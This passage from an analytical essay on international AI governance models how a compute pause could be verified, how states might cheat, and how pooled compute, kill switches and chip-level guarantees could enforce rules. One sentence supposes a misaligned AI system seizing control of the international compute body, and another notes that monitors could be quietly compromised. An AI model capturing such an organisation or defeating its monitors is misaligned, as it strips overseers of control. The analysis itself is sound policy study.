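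This complicates the lesson of the Baruch Plan, that pooled control is easier to negotiate before one side pulls ahead. Equal rivals may find it easier to agree on fair terms, but they have less time to respond when someone breaks them. A large lead, however, can make the follower more tempted to cheat. If the leader expects to win more than half the control in a race, the follower gains less from cooperating and more from a successful breakout.

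### A two-in-three chance of success

Monitoring that is just good enough to deter cheating would still let a cheat succeed 68% of the time. Cheating is then worth 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0 = 2.5, the same as cooperating. A government that calculated this way would have no reason to cheat, but one that enjoyed risk, misjudged its chances or cared more about winning than Gan assumes might try, and it would probably succeed. The American standard for adequate verification is far stricter.

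Holding a cheat's chance of success to 10% would take ln(10) ÷ 12, or 0.19 findings a month, at the start of the pause. That is six times the minimum for deterrence, and at Gan's price it would cost each country 5.2, when the pause is worth only 1.5. Even if both countries spent the whole 1.5 on monitoring, a cheat would still succeed 51% of the time. The price would have to fall by about 70% for 1.5 to cover the stricter standard. Month 18.9 is therefore when the monitoring needed for deterrence starts to cost more than the pause is worth, and a cautious government might consider the pause unsafe from the first day.

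### Invented payoffs and an uncertain threat

Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and control, and the results are very sensitive to them. If strategic control were worth 2 instead of 4, an unanswered breakout would be worth no more than cooperation, so deterring it would require no monitoring. If control were worth 8, monitors would have to detect half of all attempts instead of a third, and the pause would fail at about month 11. Governments that expect superintelligence to decide who rules the world will value control at closer to 8.

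The example also treats the follower as the winner once it passes the paused leader. But in Gan's simulation, a leader that didn't notice the cheating and restarted on schedule after three years would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, at month 39.6. The follower's temporary lead is worth as much as the example assumes only if the follower can use it before then, for example to disable the leader's programme.

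Deterrence also depends on a believable threat to restart. In the example, restarting gives 1.0 and waiting gives 0.6, so the wronged country would restart. But the AI Futures Project's illustration puts the risk of losing control of AI during an unrestrained 18-month advance at 75%, and Gan calculates 80% if two countries race. At that level of risk, the leader would rather fall behind than race, and a follower that knew this could cheat without fear of a restart. The threat becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, and at the baseline price the pause can then hold only until month 10.4.

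If an unrestrained advance carried a lower risk of 25%, the threat to restart would be believable from the start, but avoiding a race would be worth much less. The countries would stop paying for enough monitoring almost immediately, or after 5.3 months if monitoring cost half as much. The pause lasts longest when governments think a race would be very dangerous but still survivable. They may well disagree about how dangerous it would be, especially if one trusts its own safety research more than the other does.

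Finally, the price of monitoring covers money and staff but not the harm inspections do to a country's security. The pause can start only if the two together come to less than 47 per unit. If each country valued the secrets it lost to inspectors at about three-quarters of what it paid for the inspections, no agreement would be possible.

### False alarms

In Gan's model every finding is true. Real monitors make mistakes, and governments sometimes accuse rivals on weak evidence, as the United States did over Soviet nuclear tests in the 1980s. Suppose there is a chance *b* that a false alarm ends the pause and starts a race, whether or not anyone is cheating. The monitoring needed to deter stays the same, because a false alarm spoils the plans of cheats and honest countries alike. But the pause is worth less, so the countries will pay less for it:

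*critical window = 6.89 ÷ (1 − b)*

With a 10% chance of a false alarm, the critical window is 7.7 months and the pause can hold until about month 16. With a 20% chance, the window is 8.6 months and the pause ends at about month 12.

False alarms do more harm by weakening the threat to restart. A government that receives an alarm gets 1.0 if it restarts. If it waits, it gets 0.6 if the alarm is genuine but 2.5 if it is false. Let *g* be the chance that the alarm is genuine. Restarting is the better choice only if:

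*1.0 > 0.6g + 2.5(1 − g), or g > 79%*

That is a demanding standard. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival is cheating, and its monitors detect 32% of cheats. If they also raise false alarms against 1% of honest rivals, an alarm is 78% likely to be genuine, just short of the threshold. If the false alarm rate is 5%, that likelihood drops to 41%. A sensible government would then ignore the alarm, and its rival could cheat without much fear. If an agreement deterred everyone, every alarm would be false, so governments would have even more reason to ignore them.

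Investigating before restarting uses up the response window. A month's investigation has the same effect as a month's delay in restarting, which brings the deadline forward from month 18.9 to month 14.8. Inspectors would therefore need the right to visit a suspicious site within days.

The parties could instead respond to alarms with penalties, such as sanctions, and keep the pause going. A heavier penalty deters more cheats but makes membership riskier for honest countries. If monitors raised an alarm about 32% of cheats and 5% of honest members, a penalty of 2.6 or more would cancel the 0.7 that a successful cheat gains, and honest countries would still want to join. If monitors instead raised one about 25% of honest members, the penalty would have to be at least 10, but honest countries would refuse any penalty above 6. No penalty could then both deter cheating and be acceptable to honest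 countries, even if monitoring were free. More accurate monitors would make it easier to deter cheats and to persuade honest countries to join.

### How far behind is China?

Gan sets the follower's lag at six months, the middle of the four-to-eight-month range that the AI Futures Project suggested. This is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. In spring 2026, CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind. In July, CAISI (2026) found that another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, was about as capable overall as an OpenAI model released six months before it.

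The gap appears smaller for more recent models. Moonshot, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3 in July, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that it beat the leading American models in one set of coding tests. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by finding the first publicly available proprietary model with the same score on a common index. By this measure, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when Moonshot made it available for download, and its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind in November. The second figure had grown to 93 days by 3 December.

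The size of the American lead also depends on the skill being tested. When UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested Kimi K3 on a simulated attack on a company network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. In a separate set of 41 tasks, it never took full control of the target program, while the best American models did so in about 20. For a government worried about cyberattacks, the American lead may be much larger than the general rankings suggest. Raschka notes that American companies may also have stronger unreleased models, and Chinese companies may too.

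With a three-month lag, the window in Gan's model would start at six months if the follower still needed twice its lag to catch up. That is below the critical 6.89 months, so the countries could not sustain a pause at the assumed price. However, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that chip controls and a crackdown on distillation could widen the lag again, to as much as nine months. A researcher quoted by Chan and Castillo (2026), in *As the world debates the risks of AI*, calls the American lead "narrow and fragile".

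How a follower keeps up matters as much as how far behind it is. Gan derived the 81% share for diffusion from the assumed lag and catch-up time, and nobody has measured it. A joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) lends it some support, finding that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The committee wants tougher action against such copying, so it has a reason to emphasise it. If the report is right, better protection of American models would give an agreement more time. Halving diffusion would lengthen the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while halving the growth of its research capacity would lengthen it only to 13.3.

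But China may have far more computing power to fall back on than the follower in Gan's model. The AI Futures Project earlier estimated that the United States had about five times as much compute as China, with both countries' chips divided among many companies. If each country pooled its chips in one project, China's own research would run at about 45% of the American speed by Gan's square-root rule, compared with 13% in the main example. In Gan's closest case, at 42%, the window starts at 7.6 months and the pause can hold for only two and a half months.

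Cheaper monitoring would do more to make an agreement possible than a precise estimate of the gap between rivals. At half the assumed price, the critical window is 3.45 months, so even rivals three months apart could begin a pause and sustain it for about a year.

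## The tight designs: one international computing body and rules enforced by chips

Cheaper monitoring can help an AI agreement last. Tight regimes instead leave a cheat with few chips to use, either because an international body runs the largest data centres or because devices in the chips block forbidden work.

### One laboratory for the world

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a single laboratory with a worldwide monopoly on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most valuable work better than people. Members would ban training runs above 10^24 operations (the limit the MIRI draft later adopted) everywhere else, and would lower the limit as algorithms improved. Cloud companies would enforce the ban on their own customers. *Taking control* (2023) describes the same consortium and explains that it needs a worldwide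 cap on compute so that its researchers can study how to control powerful AI without having to stay ahead of competitors.

The consortium's researchers would first try to build models about as capable as GPT-4 that they could prove safe. They would move on to stronger models only if they succeeded. The laboratory would be in a neutral country, such as Singapore, and have no internet connection. Staff would know only their own part of the work and could not join a similar project after leaving.

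Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that such a large project can keep its secrets. This is a poor example, because Soviet spies at Los Alamos, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, passed details of the bomb's design to Moscow. Even the consortium's safety research could be dangerous if it leaked. For instance, a method for getting the same capability from a smaller model could make the largest models much more capable.

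Secrecy also conflicts with broad membership. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that every country could join the ban and share the benefits, but only vetted researchers would work on the most advanced systems. Most members would then have to trust an inner group. Hausenloy and colleagues deliberately leave aside whether governments would agree to the proposal.

### Joint projects modelled on CERN and Intelsat

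CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, is a popular model for a less drastic joint project. Chatham House describes its main function as providing equipment too expensive for most countries to build alone. The International Center for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* proposes a European counterpart that would spend €30–35 billion over three years and make trustworthy AI its core mission. The center's *Building CERN for AI* leaves ultimate control with the member countries, which would at first be those of the European Economic Area and partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada.

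CERN never had to stop anyone else from building a particle accelerator. A CERN for AI might do valuable safety research, but unless its members also banned rival projects, it would be one more developer competing with the others.

Intelsat, which built the first worldwide system of communications satellites, is a closer match because its technology was both profitable and strategically important. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains how the United States and its allies divided control. Under the first agreement, in 1964, the United States had 60.1% of the votes but needed another 12.5%, including some from Europe, for the most important decisions. The members also promised to negotiate a permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973 and capped the American share at 40%.

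Intelsat therefore survived a planned shift in power. The United States accepted the later terms partly because everyone expected its technical lead to shrink, and it cared most about the early decisions. A country that expected its lead in AI to grow would have much less reason to accept such terms. Armed forces also built their own satellite systems, so Intelsat never had to pool its members' most sensitive technology.

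Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts the model to AI. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. The United States would hold 52% of the votes and could make most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy an AI model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the support of two-thirds of the founders. The other eight founders would share 15% of the votes, so all nine together would hold 67%, just enough to pass a major decision.

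Half the project's data centres would be on American soil, and a US government ready to seize them would ignore a vote. Forethought therefore adds physical protections. The leaders of every founding country would have access to off-switches, and each founder would hold part of the encrypted model, which nobody could unlock without two-thirds of the founders.

The plan does less to address the rivalry with China. China could buy a stake but would not be a founder, and the project would fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Forethought wants this lead so that the project can slow down at dangerous moments, but China could see it as an attempt at dominance with eight allies.

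### The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, published in 2026, tries to include the rivals by combining pooled compute with the threat of sabotage that underlies MAIM. States would create an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources and gradually move most of the chips used for frontier AI into a few sites it supervised, beginning with the largest existing data centres. Nobody could use more than a set amount of compute for AI research anywhere else. That limit would fall as algorithms improved, so the organisation's monopoly would cover more work.

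The organisation would have a strong executive, like the Coal and Steel Community's, that its members could restrain or dismiss. The organisation itself could use advanced AI only for limited purposes, mainly to develop safer AI and to build defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases. Members would share the technologies its AI produced. Each member would also get a compute quota that took account of its population and needs. In calmer times, states would take back more of the chips that run finished models.

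Several parties could stop dangerous work independently of one another:

| Who acts | What they can do | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation | Cut off a violator's access to the best models, then to all advanced models, then to compute | A share of members that rises with the severity of the penalty |
| A minority of members | Switch off data centres remotely | About 30% of members, in the author's illustration |
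| One capable state | Attack a data centre, as a last resort | Nobody else |

The low threshold for the off-switch is meant to prevent the deadlock that protected Syria in the Security Council. If one great power and its allies shielded a dangerous project, the remaining members could still stop it. States would also keep the means to attack the organisation's data centres in case someone captured the organisation or disabled the switches. The organisation would put the data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill few people.

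### The case against looser regimes

The strategy's author doubts that inspectors could keep up with AI under national control. The author counts another threefold yearly gain from better ways of refining and using finished models, on top of the threefold gain from better training methods. The two gains multiply to roughly tenfold a year, so a hidden cluster could become about a thousand times more capable in three years without new chips. A covert project would also be harder to notice if AI did most of its research, because fewer people would change jobs, order equipment or talk about it.

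This is a good reason to doubt inspection, but it also counts against the strategy, because the organisation could not collect chips that nobody can find. Like Plan A, the strategy would have to rely on keeping honest members far ahead of any hidden project.

The better argument is about how governments use AI. Even if the United States and China had equally capable models and inspectors who never missed a forbidden training run, each could still get ahead by handing more of its factories, ministries and weapons to AI than the other did. Officials who checked the AI's decisions would slow it down, so both governments would be tempted to remove them. A government that no longer needed its citizens' work or taxes might also feel less need to listen to them, as some oil-rich governments do now. Neither the MIRI draft nor Plan A does much about this kind of race.

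The proposed remedy is extremely intrusive because the organisation would monitor every interaction between its AI systems and the outside world, including interactions with armies, intelligence agencies and companies. In Coe and Vaynman's model, rivals reject inspection when it exposes too much, and few arrangements would expose more than this one. The quotas would also give states something new to fight over, since a larger share of compute would mean a larger economy.

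### Capture, shutdown and theft

The organisation would run the most advanced AI and would know how every member used it. If a group of states, an ambitious director or a misaligned AI system gained control of it, the other members would have to notice in time, and their switches would still have to work. Members that had relied on the organisation for years might no longer employ enough experts to detect such a takeover.

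An international body could borrow some safeguards from plans for national projects. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers a project run by the US government alone. Both technical staff and leaders could start an emergency pause, employees could object through a protected channel, and the people who measured the risks would be separate from those who managed them. These rules would help guard against gradual capture, but an international body would also have to stop one country from filling the key posts.

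The off-switch creates a risk of needless shutdowns, and guarding against them makes it less likely to be used in a real emergency. Suppose there are ten members and any three can shut everything down. In a real emergency, each independently has an even chance of recognising the danger and acting, so at least three act 95% of the time. But suppose each also has an independent 10% chance in any year of wanting a shutdown for a bad reason, such as a false alarm or a trade dispute. The chance of a needless shutdown is then 7% a year. If the rule required five members, that chance would fall to 0.2%, but enough members would act in only 62% of real emergencies.

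These figures are illustrative and assume that members decide independently. If nine of the ten formed three blocs of three, and the members of each bloc always acted together, the chance of a needless shutdown under the three-member rule would rise to 27% a year. A shutdown would also do severe damage if hospitals and banks depended on the same data centres. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests a partial solution, in which a veto would stop AI research while other chips kept running approved models.

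A cheating state could also exploit the off switch. If it had 50,000 hidden chips and persuaded enough allies to switch off the common body's data centres, or attacked the sites itself, its hidden cluster could suddenly be the most powerful in the world. The strategy leaves the sites open to attack so that states can stop the common body if it is captured, but this would also help a state that had secretly built its own cluster.

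A single international site could be less likely to lose a model to thieves than several national projects. If five projects each had a 10% chance per year of losing a model, the chance that at least one would lose one that year would be 41%, compared with 5% for a single site whose better security halved the risk. Hastings-Woodhouse also cites a RAND finding that companies may be unable to keep their models from determined states without government help. But a successful theft from the common site would do more harm, because the thief would get the world's best model while honest states had given up their own projects. Splitting the encrypted model among several countries, as Forethought proposes, would reduce this risk.

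### Pressure on the leader

The strategy calls for France, Britain and the rest of Europe to press the leading AI countries, which it expects to resist. European states would form a coalition, strengthen their nuclear forces, and announce in advance that certain AI projects outside a common framework would threaten their security. They would keep the exact thresholds vague. If the projects continued, the coalition could move from trade restrictions to cyberattacks and sabotage and, as a last resort, to missile strikes on data centres, even those of an ally.

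The author calls this a warning and not a threat, because it comes with an offer of cooperation. A government whose data centres were at risk would probably still see it as a threat. The author argues that the United States would have no good reason to answer a limited strike with nuclear weapons. French leaders would have to be very sure of that before ordering a strike. Britain is an even less likely candidate, since its nuclear missiles come from a stockpile it shares with the United States.

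Even if the pressure worked, it would make the regime fragile. A state that joined out of fear would want to leave once it was strong enough to ignore the threat, and AI could make it that strong. The author acknowledges these doubts and is unsure whether the overall approach would do more good than harm.

Timing is another difficulty. The author guesses that France would not apply such pressure until AI was doing a large part of AI research. The Coal and Steel Community, the strategy's model for building an institution quickly, took almost three years to go from Schuman's proposal to its first common market. If efficiency tripled every year, the compute needed for a dangerous model would fall about twentyfold in that time.

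Forethought describes a more believable form of pressure. American companies need Dutch lithography machines and other foreign equipment to get advanced chips, so allies could offer a secure supply to a joint project and threaten to withhold it from a purely American one. The allies would also be asking for less, since the United States would keep a majority of the votes.

A leader might still prefer to race. *International Security Applications* includes a simple model of this choice. It sets the value of the present balance of power at 1 and the value of losing the race, or of a catastrophe, at 0. Let *V* be the value of winning, *d* the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and *p* the leader's chance of winning if it does not. The leader does better to join an agreement that preserves the present balance if:

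*V × (1 − d) × p < 1*

If winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10%, the leader should join unless its chance of winning is above 74%. A leader with an 80% chance would join only if it put the risk above 17%, or above 37.5% if it valued winning at 2. When winning is worth 1.5, a risk of more than one-third makes racing a bad choice even for a leader certain to beat its rival. (The published formula for this limit gives two-thirds, but that does not follow from the model's own condition.)

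These results are probably too favourable to agreement, because the model treats defeat by a rival as no better than extinction. If defeat were worth 0.5, the 74% threshold would fall to 61%. The weaker countries could offer the leader better terms, such as extra votes or a larger share of compute, but a government that expected to win and thought the risk small would still refuse.

### Chips that report and chips that refuse

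Another kind of tight regime would leave the data centres with their owners and enforce the rules through the chips. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee is a small extra processor, sealed with the AI chip in a tamper-resistant case, that checks what the chip does. It is flexible because the parties can update its rules.

In one version, the chips only report on how they are used. A processor can produce a signed statement that, for example, a training run stayed below an agreed size or a model passed a safety test, and other countries can check the statement without seeing the model. This is close to mutual inspection, since each state can still use its chips as it likes.

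In the other version, the chips enforce the rules themselves. A chip might block the training of a model above a certain size until the model had passed a test, or block the model from being sent to a chip outside the system. This is attractive because the rules would still apply to smuggled chips, and a new government could not cancel the rules by decree. But many rules are hard to build into a chip. For example, a chip cannot distinguish between a company looking for weaknesses in its own network and one looking for them in someone else's, because the computation can be the same.

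Each side would also have to trust the device. Engineers from rival countries could design it together and justify every choice to one another. Alternatively, each chip could contain two guarantee processors, one from each side, and shut down if their results differed. As an example, *International Security Applications* suggests the second processor might raise the extra cost from 5% to 10% of the chip's price.

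Inspectors would also take finished devices apart to look for tampering. If they tested one in a thousand, they would have a 63% chance of detecting a batch of 1,000 sabotaged devices, but only about a 10% chance of detecting a batch of 100. Even a small batch matters, because a single compromised device might be enough to steal a model. Even perfect new devices would not control the chips that companies already own, so inspectors would still have to count and monitor those.

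The parties would need a way to change the rules as AI advanced. In one arrangement, every major power would have to sign each update, and each update would expire after a few months so that nobody could keep using old rules. If the powers couldn't agree on the next update, the chips would lock when the current one expired. Letting a majority extend the old rules would avoid that, but members of the majority could then publicly accept stricter rules and secretly extend the old ones in their own data centres.

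### A flaw that frees one side

Onni Aarne and James Petrie, who wrote the 2025 analysis, think reporting alone would probably be more stable than enforcement, even though enforcement sounds safer. Their argument depends on what the honest country can do after the other cheats.

Suppose the chips only report on their use. If one country starts a forbidden training run, its reports stop or no longer add up. Its rival notices within days and can immediately use its own chips for the same work, so the cheating country gains only a short lead. If that lead gives it a 55% chance of winning the race, cheating is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.74, less than the 1 it would get by complying.

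Now suppose the chips enforce the rules, and one country secretly finds a flaw that lets it remove the restrictions from its own chips. Its rival's chips stay restricted, and even after the rival discovers the cheating, its engineers may need months to unlock them. If this raises the cheater's chance of winning to 85%, cheating is worth 1.15 and becomes the better choice. The 55% and 85% are illustrative, but the argument depends on the difference between them. In Gan's model, a two-month delay in restarting shortens the workable pause by eight months.

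A software flaw could free a very large number of chips from the rules at once. If a party that exploited the flaw could also veto updates, it could refuse to sign the next one, and its rivals' chips might lock completely when the old rules expired. Chips that enforce the rules would prevent most cheating for as long as they worked, but they could suddenly stop restricting the cheating party while still restricting its rivals.

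Reporting also has weaknesses. If the agreement collapsed, every country would have unrestricted chips, and the race that followed could be very fast. Reports would also come too late if a few hours of forbidden work were enough for a decisive advantage. Aarne and Petrie considered such a quick advantage implausible in 2025, but it becomes more plausible as AI takes over more of AI research. A government could also claim to have lost some of its reporting chips and then move them to a secret data centre.

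Licences that expire could solve the problem of missing chips, because the parties could refuse to renew the licence for any chip that its owner could not produce. The parties would still have to decide who could issue licences. If one government's signature were enough, a cheating government could license its own missing chips, but if every government had to sign, any one of them could shut down honest users by refusing. The 30% rule for data centres is meant as a compromise between the same two dangers.

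### One strong monitor or three weaker ones

If a central computing body or a standard chip fails, the failure affects every country that relies on it. Whether these designs are worth that risk depends on how much better they are than separate national systems and how likely they are to fail completely.

Suppose three countries monitor a rival separately, and each has a 40% chance of catching it if it cheats. If their chances are independent, all three miss it with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%, so at least one catches it about 78% of the time. A single shared monitor catches 90% of cheats while it works, but there is a 20% chance that someone has compromised it, in which case it catches nothing. Its overall chance of catching the rival is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%.

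The weaker monitors win by a small margin, and modest changes reverse the result. All the figures below are invented for illustration:

| Arrangement | Chance of catching the cheat |
|---|---|
| Three national monitors, 30% each | 66% |
| Three national monitors, 40% each | 78% |
| Three national monitors, 50% each | 88% |
| Three at 40%, but 20% of cheating is invisible to all of them | 63% |
| Common monitor, 20% chance of compromise | 72% |
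| Common monitor, 10% chance of compromise | 81% |
| Common monitor (20% chance of compromise) and three independent national ones at 40% | 94% |

With the national monitors at 40%, the common monitor is better if its chance of compromise is below about 13%. Nobody knows how to estimate that chance for a device or an organisation that does not exist yet, and a successful attacker would try to keep everyone believing the chance was low.

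The national monitors could also be less independent than they look. All three might search for the heat of large data centres and miss chips spread over many small ones, or use the same AI model to study satellite images. A shared blind spot that hid only about 8% of cheating would eliminate their advantage over the common monitor in the original example.

A hidden failure matters more when the rival cheats repeatedly. If the rival cheats three times, the independent national monitors would miss all three only about 1% of the time, because they get a new chance to detect it each time. The common monitor would miss all three about 20% of the time, because once compromised it would probably stay compromised. National monitors with a permanent blind spot would also keep missing the cheating.

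The safest arrangement in the table combines a common monitoring system with countries' own intelligence. It works only if countries keep funding their own intelligence after they build the common system, and if their analysts do not simply copy the common system's findings. Aarne and Petrie expect intelligence agencies to keep searching for violations even when the chips have built-in guarantees. A country that gave up its own monitoring to save money would lose its best chance of noticing that the common system had failed.
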